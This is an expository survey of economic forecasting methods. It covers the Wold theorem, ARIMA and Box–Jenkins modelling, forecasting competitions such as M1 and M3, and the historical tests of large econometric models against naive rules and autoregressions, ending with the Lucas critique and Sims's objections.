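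yₜ = dₜ + eₜ + ψ₁eₜ₋₁ + ψ₂eₜ₋₂ + …

The term dₜ is the part of the series that its past predicts perfectly, such as an exactly regular wave. The shocks e have constant variance and are uncorrelated with one another, and the squares of the weights ψ have a finite sum. *Minimax-robust estimation problems for stationary stochastic sequences* (2024) connects the theorem to forecasting. The best linear forecast keeps the terms whose shocks have already happened and sets future shocks to zero.

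The theorem does not show that the best forecast is linear. Suppose each shock is +1 or −1 with equal probability, like a coin toss, and

yₜ = eₜ + 0.8 × eₜ₋₁ × eₜ₋₂

All the autocorrelations of this series (its correlations with its own past values) are zero. The best linear forecast is therefore always zero, and its mean squared error is 1.64. But y always has the same sign as the latest shock, so a forecaster can work out every past shock from the data. After two values with the same sign, the next value averages 0.8, and after two with opposite signs it averages −0.8. This nonlinear rule has a mean squared error of 1.

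If the shocks were independent, no other rule could beat the best linear forecast, but the theorem does not guarantee independence. Diebold's conclusion from the theorem that models of the Slutsky–Yule type are "the only game in town" is therefore right for linear forecasts but too strong for forecasts in general. *Asymptotic behavior of the prediction error for stationary sequences* (2022) also gives a practical reason for using only linear rules. The best linear forecast depends only on the covariances of the series, which a forecaster can estimate from a single run of data, while the best forecast of any kind may depend on the whole joint distribution.

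No one can estimate the infinitely many weights in Wold's sum from 100 observations. In their 1970 book, Box and Jenkins approximated the sum with a few coefficients and gave a procedure for choosing them. Most forecasters had handled trends by fitting a straight line through time. Box and Jenkins instead took differences between successive observations, which lets every shock move the trend.

### The models

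An autoregression of order p, or AR(p), uses p lags of the series:

yₜ = c + φ₁yₜ₋₁ + φ₂yₜ₋₂ + … + φₚyₜ₋ₚ + eₜ

A moving average of order q, or MA(q), uses q past shocks:

yₜ = c + eₜ + θ₁eₜ₋₁ + θ₂eₜ₋₂ + … (q lagged shocks)

An ARIMA(p,d,q) model takes the differences of the series d times and then applies both kinds of term to the result. If w is the differenced series, then

wₜ = c + φ₁wₜ₋₁ + … + φₚwₜ₋ₚ + eₜ + θ₁eₜ₋₁ + … (q lagged shocks)

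With d = 1, the constant c gives the series a steady drift up or down. Box and Jenkins put minus signs in front of the θ terms, so a θ of −0.4 here is 0.4 in their book.

The coefficients must meet two conditions. The first is that they make the differenced series stationary. With one lag, φ must lie between −1 and 1. With more lags, every solution z of 1 − φ₁z − … − φₚzᵖ = 0, real or complex, must have an absolute value greater than 1.

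The second condition is invertibility, which allows the forecaster to recover the shocks from the observed values. With one moving-average term, θ also has to lie between −1 and 1. An MA(1) model with θ = −0.4 has the same autocorrelations as one with θ = −2.5 (−0.34 at lag 1 and zero beyond), so the forecaster cannot use them to choose between the two. The forecaster calculates each shock from the one before, using eₜ = wₜ − θeₜ₋₁. An error in the first shock is multiplied by 0.4 each period when θ = −0.4 and by 2.5 when θ = −2.5, so only the first model is usable.

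### A worked ARIMA(0,1,1) forecast

Suppose a firm's monthly sales follow

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + eₜ − 0.4eₜ₋₁

The latest value is 100 and the latest shock was 5, so the forecast for this month was 95. The best guess for next month's shock is zero, so the forecast is 100 − 0.4 × 5 = 98. For the month after that, both shocks in the equation lie in the future, so the forecast stays at 98, as it does at every later horizon. In this model, 40% of each shock disappears after one month and the other 60% is permanent.

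The same forecast comes from exponential smoothing, a method that Robert Brown and Charles Holt developed in the 1950s, largely for inventory control. It sets the new forecast to a weighted average of the latest value and the previous forecast. Since the latest shock is the latest value minus the previous forecast F, the ARIMA forecast is

yₜ − 0.4(yₜ − F) = 0.6yₜ + 0.4F

which is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 95 = 98. The weight on the latest value is always 1 + θ. Written out in full, the forecast puts a weight of 0.6 on the latest value, 0.24 on the one before, 0.096 on the one before that, and so on. With θ = 0 the weight is 1 and the rule becomes the no-change forecast. As θ approaches −1 the rule approaches a plain average of the whole history. Holt's method adds a smoothed trend to the smoothed level, and its forecasts match those of an ARIMA(0,2,2) model.

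The forecast is flat, but its uncertainty grows with each month ahead. One month ahead, the error is a single shock. Each further month adds 0.6 of another shock, which raises the error variance by 0.36 times the shock variance. The error variance h months ahead is therefore 1 + 0.36(h − 1) times the shock variance. The table assumes normally distributed shocks with a standard deviation of 4.

| Months ahead | Forecast | Error variance (multiple of shock variance) | 95% range |
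|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 1.00 | 90.2 to 105.8 |
| 2 | 98 | 1.36 | 88.9 to 107.1 |
| 4 | 98 | 2.08 | 86.7 to 109.3 |
| 12 | 98 | 4.96 | 80.5 to 115.5 |

### The Box–Jenkins procedure

If the fluctuations in a series grow in proportion to its level, as they do in many sales series, the forecaster first takes logarithms. If the autocorrelations fall very slowly as the lag grows, the forecaster then takes differences and checks the autocorrelations again.

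The next step is to choose the orders p and q. Box and Jenkins did this by comparing the autocorrelations with the partial autocorrelations. The partial autocorrelation at lag 3, for example, is the coefficient on the third lag in a regression on the first three lags. In an AR(2) model, the partial autocorrelations drop to zero after lag 2 while the ordinary ones fade gradually. In an MA(2) model, the pattern is reversed. If both fade, the series probably needs both autoregressive and moving-average terms. With 100 observations, an estimated autocorrelation must be larger than about 0.2 in absolute value to be distinguished from noise. If the differenced sales series had an autocorrelation of −0.34 at lag 1 and nothing notable after that, the forecaster would choose ARIMA(0,1,1).

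Real autocorrelation patterns are often less clear. In a comment on a forecasting competition, Michael Geurts thought two experienced forecasters would probably choose different models from the same autocorrelations. Information criteria, which date from the 1970s, replace this inspection with a score, and the forecaster chooses the model with the lowest one. Akaike's criterion (AIC) is roughly the number of observations times the logarithm of the residual variance, plus 2 for each coefficient. The Schwarz criterion (BIC) adds the logarithm of the number of observations for each coefficient instead of 2. With 100 observations, an extra coefficient lowers AIC only if it cuts the residual variance by more than about 2%, and lowers BIC only if it cuts it by more than about 4.5%.

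The third step is estimation. The shocks in the moving-average terms are not in the data, so the computer has to search for the coefficients. Suppose the first three monthly changes in sales are 3, −1 and 2. The computer tries θ = −0.4 and sets the shock before the sample to zero. The first shock is then 3, the second is −1 + 0.4 × 3 = 0.2, and the third is 2 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 2.08. Their squares sum to 13.4, compared with 14 for θ = 0. The computer does this over the whole series for many values of θ and keeps the one with the smallest sum. Maximum likelihood treats the starting shocks more carefully but usually gives similar answers in long series.

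The forecaster then checks the residuals. If they are still correlated over time, the model has missed something predictable, and the forecaster goes back to order selection. The Box–Pierce test multiplies the number of observations by the sum of the first several squared residual autocorrelations. The test is weak. If 100 residuals from an ARIMA(0,1,1) model have ten autocorrelations of 0.1 each, the statistic is 10, well below the roughly 17 needed to reject the model at the 5% level. Paul Newbold, who ran an early comparison of forecasting methods with Clive Granger, recalled that the test rarely if ever rejected their models, although many of their initial choices were shaky. In 1978 Greta Ljung and Box published a version that works better in small samples.

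### Seasonal terms and automatic selection

Monthly data usually also need terms at lag 12. Forecasters write such a model as (p,d,q) × (P,D,Q)₁₂, where the capital letters count autoregressive terms, differences and moving-average terms at yearly spacing. Box and Jenkins' example was the monthly number of international airline passengers, and their (0,1,1) × (0,1,1)₁₂ model of its logarithm is now known as the airline model. To forecast this July, it starts from last July's value and adds the growth from last June to this June. If last July was 120, last June was 110 and this June was 116, the starting figure is 126. The model then corrects for the shocks of this June and of June and July last year, much as the simpler model subtracted 0.4 of the last shock.

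The procedure takes time, and a retailer with thousands of products cannot inspect every series. Fuleky describes the 2008 algorithm of Rob Hyndman and Yeasmin Khandakar, which made ARIMA forecasting practical on this scale. It uses unit-root tests to choose the number of differences and an information criterion to choose the other orders. It starts with a few simple models and moves step by step to similar ones with better scores, rather than trying every possible model.

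Evidence from the 1980s suggested that forecasters would lose little accuracy by automating the choice of model. *Forecasting by Extrapolation* (Armstrong, 1984) cites an experiment in which students with a little instruction did as well with Box–Jenkins methods as experts. In another study, an automatic program was about as accurate as an expert's models of the same series.

### Forecasting several periods ahead

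A six-month-ahead ARIMA forecast normally applies a one-month model six times, as in the earlier autoregression example. This is called an iterated forecast. A direct forecast instead uses a separate equation for each horizon, such as a regression of sales on sales six months earlier.

If the one-month model is right, the iterated forecast is more accurate because it uses the data more efficiently. If the model is wrong, its errors can build up. Suppose a persistent series contains a lot of measurement noise, so that its autocorrelations are 0.5 at lag 1, 0.45 at lag 2 and 0.36 at lag 4. A one-lag autoregression has a coefficient of 0.5. When the series is 4 above its mean, the iterated forecast is 1 above the mean two periods ahead and only 0.25 above it four periods ahead. The direct forecasts are more accurate, at 1.8 and about 1.4 above the mean. Adding lags to the autoregression can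 remove most of the difference, because with enough lags it can represent the slow decline in the autocorrelations.

In 2006 Massimiliano Marcellino, James Stock and Mark Watson compared the two approaches on 170 monthly US economic series from 1959 to 2002. The iterated forecasts were usually more accurate, especially when the models could have many lags, and their advantage grew with the horizon. This suggests that, for typical economic data, the noise from estimating a separate equation for each horizon reduces accuracy more than the errors in a reasonably flexible one-period model do.

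### ARIMA against exponential smoothing

By the early 1970s ARIMA models were popular with economists, partly because they had forecast about as well as much larger economic models. They also did well in Newbold and Granger's 1974 comparison. In 1979 Spyros Makridakis and Michèle Hibon compared many methods on 111 series and found that simple ones, such as exponential smoothing, were often more accurate. They presented the results to the Royal Statistical Society, and R-bloggers' *A brief history of time series forecasting competitions* quotes some of the reactions. Chris Chatfield found it hard to believe that the Box–Jenkins method, "if properly applied", could be worse than so many simple ones. Warren Gilchrist wondered if Makridakis and Hibon had computed the starting values badly. In reply to Maurice Priestley, they wrote that "empirical evidence is in disagreement with his theoretical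 arguments".

One complaint was that a single person had run all the methods, so Makridakis organised a competition, now called M1, in which specialists ran their own. Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues (1982), in *The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods*, reported results for 24 methods and 1,001 series, of which 181 were yearly, 203 quarterly and 617 monthly. The series included company sales, industry output, national accounts and population data. The organisers held back the last 6 values of each yearly series, 8 of each quarterly series and 18 of each monthly series, and scored the forecasts against them on five measures. Allan Andersen, the Box–Jenkins specialist, spent more than an hour on each series, so he forecast only 111, which the organisers chose by taking every ninth series.

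No method was the most accurate throughout. On yearly data, the Box–Jenkins forecasts were about as accurate as single exponential smoothing, which has no trend, and Holt's method, which includes a trend, was more accurate than either. On monthly data, single smoothing of seasonally adjusted figures did relatively better than Box–Jenkins. Simple methods did best on company data, and more complex ones did best on national data, which has less noise. Makridakis and colleagues suspected that some complex methods projected too much trend into the future.

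The margins over very simple rules were small. *Commentary on the Makridakis Time Series Competition (M-Competition)* (Armstrong and Lusk, 1983) includes an analysis by Robert McLaughlin of 68 monthly series at horizons of up to a year. The no-change forecast missed by 20% on average. An adaptive form of exponential smoothing, the best of 15 methods, reduced this error by 38%, but much of the gain came from predicting the seasonal pattern. After seasonal adjustment, only six of the 15 methods beat the no-change forecast.

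Armstrong reviewed the wider evidence the following year. Of 39 published comparisons, 21 found negligible differences between simple and complex methods, 11 favoured complex methods and 7 favoured simple ones. Later work had challenged three of the 11, and another three showed only that exponential smoothing beat an even simpler method, which left five in favour of complex methods and seven in favour of simple ones. Armstrong rated the complexity of each method himself, so the exact count matters less than the large number of ties.

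The third competition, M3, was bigger and included more commercial software. *The M3-Competition* (Makridakis and Hibon, 2000) compared 24 methods on 3,003 series: 645 yearly, 756 quarterly, 1,428 monthly and 174 others, according to the data files of the International Institute of Forecasters. The main measure was the symmetric percentage error, which divides the size of each error by the average of the forecast and the actual value.

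| M3 entry | Average symmetric percentage error |
|---|---|
| Theta | 13.01 |
| ForecastPro (chose between several kinds of model) | 13.19 |
| ForecastX | 13.49 |
| ForecastPro, ARIMA models only | 14.01 |
| Autobox, an ARIMA program (three entries) | 14.41 to 15.33 |

The ARIMA entries trailed the winning Theta method, which is itself close to an ARIMA model. Theta is exponential smoothing plus a drift equal to half the slope of a straight line fitted to the data, and smoothing with a drift is an ARIMA(0,1,1) model with a constant. The ARIMA programs therefore seem to have lost because of how they chose and estimated models, not because the family lacked a good one. Later software narrowed the gap. In a recalculation that gave Theta 12.76, an automatic ARIMA routine of the Hyndman–Khandakar type scored 13.57, automatically selected smoothing scored 13.07, and the average of their forecasts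 scored 12.77. The later routines' designers could study the M3 data, so these scores are not quite comparable with those of the original entrants.

### Objections and replies

In the 1983 commentary, Newbold asked how exponential smoothing could beat ARIMA models when it is itself an ARIMA model that the forecaster could have chosen. Newbold answered that outliers often led to the wrong choice. Suppose a series follows a random walk with 100 monthly changes, and someone records one value with an error ten times the usual size of a change. The differences then contain a jump of +10 followed by one of −10, which by themselves push the lag-1 autocorrelation to about −0.33. An ARIMA(0,1,1) model with θ = −0.4 would produce almost the same autocorrelation, so the forecaster would probably fit one, although the no-change forecast is the right one.

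Noise in the estimated coefficients also makes forecasts less accurate. Armstrong cites a result that each unnecessary coefficient raises the mean squared error by a fraction 1/n, where n is the number of observations. With 50 observations, each one raises the mean squared error by 2% and the RMSE by about 1%. This is probably too little to explain all of the ARIMA entries' shortfall in accuracy in M3.

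Newbold also objected that 22 of the 24 methods in M1 ran automatically, whereas a sensible forecaster would start by graphing the data. Robert Fildes replied that most forecasting, such as inventory forecasting, has to be automatic. Robert Carbone added that, in another experiment, neither expertise nor individual analysis nor judgemental revision had improved accuracy. However, both that experiment and M1 gave people little information beyond the numbers. The second competition, M2, ran in real time and let forecasters use what they knew about the industries, but Armstrong later noted that they did not. The competitions are therefore a good guide to routine forecasting but show less about how well analysts forecast when they use knowledge beyond the data.

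David Pack criticised M1 for testing each series from only one starting date. He applied the airline model to the airline data and found that the mean squared error over the next twelve months varied by a factor of 2.4 across seven neighbouring starting dates. Carbone and Andersen responded with 1,528 one-step forecasts from many dates, comparing Box–Jenkins with Carbone's own method, an autoregression whose coefficients change over time. Box–Jenkins had an average percentage error of 10.3 from the single date and 9.8 from many dates, while Carbone's method had 9.8 and 10.2. The differences are minor, as Carbone said, but the ranking of the two methods reversed, so Pack was right that a single date cannot separate methods this close.

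The ranking of methods also depended on the error measure. Newbold pointed out that averaging squared errors across series gives most of the weight to series with large numbers, so multiplying some series by 1,000 would change the ranking. Andersen preferred a geometric average of the one-step errors, which avoids this problem. On that measure, Box–Jenkins was slightly better than the simpler methods at short horizons in the quarterly and monthly data, as Newbold and Granger had found, and the choice of method hardly mattered at longer horizons. Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos (2020) write that simple smoothing was more accurate than ARIMA in the 1979 study, M1 and M2, but given Andersen's result, it is fairer to describe M1 as a tie at short horizons.

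### What ARIMA models assume, and how failures show

An ARIMA model assumes that the forecaster has taken the right number of differences. With too few, the autocorrelations fall slowly and the autoregressive coefficients add up to nearly 1. The usual sign of too many is an estimated moving-average coefficient θ close to −1, because a moving-average term of that size almost cancels a difference. For example, differencing a series of independent shocks around a fixed mean doubles its variance and creates a lag-1 autocorrelation of −0.5.

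Over-differencing does little harm if the model contains a moving-average term that offsets the extra difference, since the forecast is then close to the historical average. Without that term, the model makes a no-change forecast for a series that always returns to its mean. The RMSE is then 41% higher than it needs to be, and the calculated uncertainty grows with the horizon although the true uncertainty does not. A second unnecessary difference causes larger errors, because the forecasts extend the latest slope indefinitely. If sales rose by 3 last month, an ARIMA(0,2,0) model forecasts a rise of 3 every month from then on. Autocorrelations alone often cannot settle how many differences to take, and neither can formal unit-root tests.

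Linearity is harder to check because the usual residual tests detect only linear patterns. The coin-toss series above would pass them all. Correlations between squared residuals, or between residuals and products of earlier ones, can reveal nonlinear patterns. Clusters of large residuals suggest that the shock variance changes over time. In that case the point forecasts may still be good, but the ranges around them will be too narrow in turbulent periods and too wide in calm ones.

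ARIMA models also assume constancy. *The Impact of Empirical Accuracy Studies On Time Series Analysis and Forecasting* cites the competition results as a reason to re-examine this assumption, and its citation analysis found that theorists had taken little account of those results. Differencing gives some protection against a shift in the mean. If the mean of a series drops from 100 to 90 and stays there, an ARIMA(0,1,1) model with θ = −0.4 forecasts 94 after one observation at the new level, then 91.6, then 90.6. An undifferenced autoregression keeps forecasting too high, as in the earlier example of a location shift. Even after re-estimation, the old data keep its estimated mean too high for a long time. The problem appears in the residuals as a run of errors with the same sign.

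## Did simple rules forecast as well as large economic models?

Economists began comparing large models with simple rules about twenty years before Box and Jenkins published their book. In the late 1940s Andrew Marshall checked Klein's model of the United States, fitted to interwar data, against the figures for 1946 and 1947. The consumption equation's estimates were about 15% too low in both years. The output equation's estimate for 1947 was $38 billion too high, when actual private output was about $87 billion (both in 1934 prices).

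Marshall also compared the equations with two rules that use no economics, which he called naive models. One is the no-change forecast. The other, the same-change forecast, adds the latest change to the latest value, so if a series has just gone from 90 to 100, the forecast is 110.

### The tests on annual models

Christ replaced the equations that had failed Marshall's test, then forecast 1948 from the revised model's reduced form, estimated directly by least squares. The table gives the size of the error for five of the 13 variables. The wage bill is in billions of current dollars, the price level is an index with 1934 equal to 1, and the rest are in billions of 1934 dollars.

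| Variable | Actual 1948 value | Model's error | No-change error | Same-change error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private output | 90.3 | 17.8 | 3.0 | 11.0 |
| Disposable income | 79.9 | 9.0 | 1.7 | 13.5 |
| Consumption | 82.8 | 2.6 | 1.1 | 5.9 |
| Private wage bill | 114.7 | 7.1 | 10.0 | 3.2 |
| Price level | 2.03 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

Each naive rule forecast 7 of the 13 variables more accurately than the model did. The model tended to beat the no-change forecast on variables that moved more than usual in 1948, such as the wage bill, but Christ found no way to tell in advance which variables those would be.

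Nine of the ten estimated equations nevertheless passed a test of whether they fitted 1948 about as well as the sample years. The test was easy to pass because it used the actual 1948 values of the variables on the right-hand side, such as income in the consumption equation, and allowed larger errors for equations with imprecise coefficients. One version of the wage-bill equation passed although it gave 24 billion dollars instead of the actual 115 billion.

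Klein attacked the test in a comment printed with Christ's paper. Christ's data showed real output falling by more than 10% between 1946 and 1947, while employment rose by 2.5 million and the Federal Reserve's index of industrial production rose from 170 to 187. Klein thought that the data were wrong and that a competent forecaster would not have used the model so mechanically. He solved six of the equations together, with the price level supplied from outside, and beat both naive rules on four of the six variables. The other two, income and consumption, were the most important, and his figures for them, 68 billion and 73 billion, were both about 10 billion or more too low. Klein added that one year's test shows practically nothing about the method, which seems right for both his results and Christ's.

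In another comment, Milton Friedman defended the naive rules as a yardstick, not as serious ways to forecast. The no-change forecast assumes that no forces are causing change. Friedman argued that a model that cannot beat it has not captured any of the forces that move the economy from one year to the next.

Klein's next model, an annual one he built with Goldberger, went through the same kind of test. Koopmans (1956), in *The Klein-Goldberger Forecasts for 1951, 1952 and 1954, Compared with Naive-Model Forecasts*, used only three years, still a very small sample. Cooper (1972), in *The Predictive Performance of Quarterly Econometric Models of the United States*, reviewed the other early comparisons. In Christ's tests, the naive rules beat the first two versions of the model. Daniel Suits then found that a later version beat the rules Christ had used.

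Suits's result in favor of the models depended on a weak benchmark. Jon Cunnyngham later compared the Klein-Goldberger model with autoregressions, and the autoregressions forecast better. An autoregression is harder to beat because it includes both naive rules as special cases. The no-change forecast puts a weight of 1 on the latest value, and the same-change forecast puts 2 on the latest value and −1 on the one before. An autoregression estimates its weights from the data, so it can use these or better ones.

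### What a forecaster is allowed to know

Christ gave the model the actual 1948 values of the exogenous variables, so these were *ex post* forecasts. For *ex ante* forecasts, he would have had to guess those values.

In the earlier quarterly example, a wrong guess of 5 for investment put the income forecast out by 10. An *ex post* forecast avoids this error because it uses the actual investment figure. An ARIMA model of income has no information about an unexpected change in investment, so it also misses by 10. An *ex post* comparison therefore favours the structural model.

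*An Analysis of the Forecasting Properties of U.S. Econometric Models* (Evans, Haitovsky and colleagues, 1972) describes an extreme case, a "model" consisting only of the identity that gross national product (GNP) equals the price level times real output, with both treated as exogenous. Its *ex post* forecasts are always perfect, but it is useless for actual forecasting.

Friedman thought the *ex post* test was the correct one for Christ's purpose, because the model only predicted the endogenous variables for given values of the exogenous ones. *Ex ante* errors can also be misleading. In late 1967 many American forecasters assumed that a 10% tax surcharge would apply throughout 1968, but it took effect only in July. Evans and colleagues argue that a forecast that was wrong only because of this delay was better than one that assumed no surcharge and happened to be right. Governments may also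 react to a forecast of recession and prevent it.

A business deciding which forecast to buy still needs the *ex ante* record, because it won't know next year's exogenous values when it buys. If a model loses to a simple rule even when given the actual exogenous values, that is stronger evidence against its equations than an *ex ante* loss, because the actual values gave the model an advantage.

### Seven quarterly models against autoregressions

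By the late 1960s there were enough quarterly models for a fair comparison. Earlier comparisons had used forecasts published by the models' builders, so each model had its own sample, forecast dates and exogenous variables. Cooper took seven models of the United States, each determining between 4 and 31 variables, and re-estimated them all on the same data, ending in 1960, by methods equivalent in large samples to two-stage least squares. Cooper made *ex post* forecasts, one quarter ahead, for the 20 quarters from 1961 to 1965. The benchmark for each variable was an autoregression with up to eight lags.

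| Forecasting method | RMSE, real GNP | RMSE, GNP in current dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | 7.1 | 5.7 |
| Fromm | 4.6 | 11.7 |
| Goldfeld | 11.3 | 15.0 |
| Liu | 12.2 | 16.1 |
| Office of Business Economics (OBE) | 16.0 | 15.1 |
| Klein | 16.7 | 8.1 |
| Friend-Taubman | 19.6 | 21.6 |
| Wharton | 48.8 | 29.7 |

(The figures, in billions of dollars, are the square roots of the mean squared errors that Cooper reports.) Only one model beat the autoregression for real GNP, and none did for GNP in current dollars.

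The models did best on spending. Fromm's model gave the best forecasts of business investment in plant and equipment, and the Wharton model gave the best forecasts of inventory investment. The autoregressions beat the best model for about 30% of the variables on the spending side of the national accounts, about 90% on the income side, and nearly all price indexes and financial variables. This comparison favors the models, because nobody in 1960 could have known which model would forecast each variable best.

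Cooper's treatment of the models was rough in places. The Friend-Taubman model worked in half-years, so Cooper converted it to quarters and added trends. The tests also held tax rates constant, although Congress cut taxes in 1964 and a working forecaster would have allowed for the cut. Cooper answered that effective tax rates had moved little. The effective corporate rate, for example, stayed between about 41% and 51% from 1949 to 1965. A horizon of one quarter also suits autoregressions, because a series' own past values matter most in the short run.

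In the same year, Nelson (1972), in *The Prediction Performance of the FRB-MIT-PENN Model of the U.S. Economy*, tested the much larger FRB-MIT-Penn model, which the Federal Reserve Board, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Pennsylvania had developed together. Nelson compared its one-quarter-ahead forecasts with those of small ARIMA models. The large model generally had smaller errors within the period used to estimate it, but the ARIMA models were more accurate for most variables after that period. Nelson also combined the two sets of forecasts and found that the ARIMA forecasts deserved a substantial weight, so the large model was not using all the information in each variable's own past.

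Cooper and Nelson used different models and different versions of the simple rule, but their results agree. Together they are much stronger evidence than Christ's results for a single year. Cooper's and Nelson's results do not cover horizons of a year or more, which matter more to governments.

### How much did judgement add?

Model builders replied that nobody forecast with unadjusted models. Evans made his first forecasts with an early version of the Wharton model in 1963 without any adjustments, which he and his co-authors later attributed to "a certain naivete". After that, the Wharton forecasters routinely changed the intercepts of their equations.

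Haitovsky, Treyz and Su (1974), in *Comparisons of Macroeconomic Forecasts*, measured how much adjustments improved the Wharton and OBE forecasts. They re-ran the forecasts without adjustments, with a mechanical adjustment based on recent residuals, and with the forecasters' own adjustments. Without adjustments, the Wharton model's forecasts of disposable income missed by about 25 billion dollars on average in the first forecast quarter. The mechanical adjustment reduced the average error to below 10 billion. Most of the original error came from the wage equations, whose errors kept the same sign for many quarters. The gains were smaller for the OBE model. One quarter ahead, a mechanical adjustment cut its RMSE from 10.3 to 7.2 billion for GNP in current dollars, but only from 4.8 to 4.4 billion for real GNP.

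The forecasters' own adjustments usually improved on the mechanical ones, partly because they were already halfway through the first quarter they were forecasting. If early figures put unemployment at 6% and the model gave 7%, the forecaster could shift the unemployment equation until the model gave about 6.1%.

With the forecasters' adjustments included, the Wharton *ex ante* forecasts, which used guessed values of the exogenous variables, were surprisingly more accurate than the *ex post* forecasts, which used the true values. Haitovsky and colleagues inferred that the forecasters had chosen some adjustments to bring the results into line with their own view of the economy. Some of the guesses about exogenous variables may have served the same purpose.

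The builders were therefore right that Cooper's test understated the accuracy of published forecasts. This is probably true of the Wharton model, given the very large errors he reported for it. Cooper cites a study by Gerard Adams and Evans in which the published Wharton forecasts beat those of several leading business economists over five years, although Adams and Evans had both worked with the model. But the builders' reply gives little support to the equations themselves, because much of the gain in accuracy came from a rule that carries recent errors forward, and an autoregression does something similar automatically.

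Klein and Christ disagreed in 1951 about what a forecasting method should achieve. Klein wanted the best possible forecast with the means available, while Christ wanted a method that independent workers could repeat with the same result, because otherwise nobody could test it. Clients mostly preferred Klein's approach. Backhouse and Cherrier (2019), in *The ordinary business of macroeconometric modelling*, argue that once modelling became a business, intercept adjustments were part of what customers paid for.

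### Could a poor forecaster still give good policy advice?

Christ also defended structural models by arguing that they may predict the effects of a change in policy, which a naive rule cannot do even if it forecasts equally well. Predicting these effects was a main purpose of the FRB-MIT-Penn model. According to Backhouse and Cherrier, the Federal Reserve wanted to know how its actions affected the rest of the economy. The project's academic leaders, Franco Modigliani and Albert Ando, wanted to settle a dispute with Friedman over whether money or spending drove output.

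Friedman rejected the defence. He said that a no-change rule does make a prediction about policy, that policy has no effect. Economists estimate the effects of policy from the same year-to-year changes that the model had just failed to predict, so trusting the model on policy was "a pure act of faith".

Friedman was right that there was not yet good reason to trust the model, but forecasting contests cannot show that policy has no effect. Suppose private investment falls by 5 and the government, relying on a correct model, raises its own spending by 5. Income stays the same, so the no-change forecast is exactly right even though government spending has a large effect. The no-change forecast becomes more accurate as the government gets better at stabilising the economy.

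### Why the simple rules did so well

A correct model with constant and precisely known coefficients forecasts at least as well as an autoregression on average, because it uses both the relevant past values and current information. The large models must therefore have had wrong equations, coefficients that changed, or coefficients that the data were insufficient to estimate precisely. Christ, for example, had only 22 or 23 annual observations for each equation.

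Many of the equations neglected dynamics, the way one period's values depend on earlier ones, whereas ARIMA models consist almost entirely of such dependence. Households adjust their spending slowly, so last year's spending helps to predict this year's. Christ's simplest consumption equation, with only income and a time trend, missed 1948 consumption by 7.2 billion dollars. When he replaced some of the guesswork about the postwar boom with a single lag of consumption, the error fell to 3.6 billion. He ran this equation only after seeing how the others had failed, so it is not a clean test. Four of his ten main equations also had shocks that were correlated over time, which usually indicates missing lags.

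Cooper suspected that structural change was the main cause of the models' forecast errors. For each variable, he divided the sum of the 20 squared forecast errors by the mean squared error in the estimation period. Without structural change, the ratio should be around 20, and he took anything above 31.4 as evidence of change. The ratio for real consumption in the Friend-Taubman model was 268. Most spending equations, apart from those for inventories, had ratios above 31.4, as did most equations for employment and interest rates.

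The test is too harsh because estimation minimizes the errors within the sample. Somewhat larger errors afterwards are normal even if the economy has not changed. Cooper also found no clear link between passing the test and forecasting well.

In *Tests for Structural Change and Prediction Intervals for the Reduced Forms*, Muench, Rolnick and colleagues tested an early version of the FRB-MIT model, which had 75 estimated equations. They drew random coefficients and shocks consistent with the original estimates and solved the model for the nine quarters from late 1968 to the end of 1970. They repeated this 300 times and compared the spread of forecasts with what happened. The actual GNP price index lay outside the whole spread in every quarter. Since the spread already allowed for chance and imprecise coefficients, something in the way the model explained prices was probably wrong or had changed.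 However, the calculation assumed that shocks to different equations were unrelated, and correlated shocks might have widened the spread.

### The Lucas critique

Lucas argued in 1976 that people's habits change with policy because their expectations depend on how the government usually behaves. This is one reason a model's coefficients shift.

Suppose households spread any extra income evenly over two years, and the government sometimes raises a benefit. Under the old policy, 80% of any increase lasts into the following year. A household that receives an extra 10 this year expects another 8 next year, so it spends half the total, 9, this year. An economist who regresses spending on benefits finds a coefficient of 0.9.

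The government now announces a one-off payment of 10. The economist's equation predicts that spending will rise by 9 this year. But households expect nothing more next year, so they spend 5 now and save 5. They still follow the same rule of spreading income over two years, but the coefficient has dropped from 0.9 to 0.5 because the policy is different.

Lucas's critique matters most for conditional forecasts, which predict what would happen if the government did something new. As long as the government keeps behaving as it has, 0.9 is the right number for an unconditional forecast. Lucas accepted that the large models were suited to short-term forecasting, but he denied that success in such forecasting was evidence for their policy advice.

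The Lucas critique does apply to unconditional forecasts if policy changes during the forecast period and the forecaster does not allow for it. The problem is then a special case of structural change, which affects simple rules too. In the example, extra benefits used to last, so extra spending did too. An autoregression fitted under the old policy would forecast that the rise in spending after a one-off payment lasts longer than it does. The Lucas critique alone therefore does not easily explain the success of simple rules in the 1960s.

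Lucas and Thomas Sargent went further in 1978 and declared that the Keynesian models had failed because they lacked a sound basis in theory or statistics. Backhouse and Cherrier quote Ando's reply that theory mostly describes economies at rest, while the data come from an economy in motion. Modellers therefore had to simplify heavily and check their simplifications informally against many kinds of evidence. Ando added that the alternatives also rested on assumptions that nobody could verify directly.

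## What did vector autoregressions change?

Sims argued in *Macroeconomics and Reality* (1980) that a large model could forecast well even if its equations were wrong. He accepted that governments and businesses had good reason to use such models, but not that the equations described the separate behaviour of consumers, workers, savers and firms. That claim depended on a long list of exclusions, such as the assumption that a certain price affects spending but not the supply of labour, and Sims called the resulting identification "incredible".

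### Why Sims did not believe the exclusions

Model builders usually specified one equation at a time. An economist who studies only the demand for meat can safely leave out most other prices, since each has little effect. This becomes a problem when many such equations form one system. Consumption, labour supply and the demand for bonds are all choices of the same households, so a variable that affects one belongs, in principle, in the equations for all of them. Economic theory gave no reason to put different variables in each equation, so builders who did this were relying on hunches about psychology.

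Sims thought some exclusions were credible, such as leaving the weather out of the demand for grain, but he thought there were few of them relative to the number of equations in a large model.

Expectations weaken even plausible reasons for leaving a variable out of an equation. The temperature in Brazil does not change how much Americans like coffee, but it can still affect American demand, because people who read about a frost there may stock up before the price rises.

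Lagged variables caused another problem. Model builders had counted them toward the order condition for identifying an equation. Michio Hatanaka had shown that this is legitimate only if the economist knows exactly how many lags each equation contains. Otherwise each endogenous variable on the right-hand side needs its own exogenous variable from elsewhere in the system. One version of the FRB-MIT model had over 90 exogenous variables, but Sims thought that many of them were exogenous only by default. The builders took farm prices and exports as given because explaining them would have been a lot of work. They took federal spending as given because the government sets it, even though the government responds to the economy.

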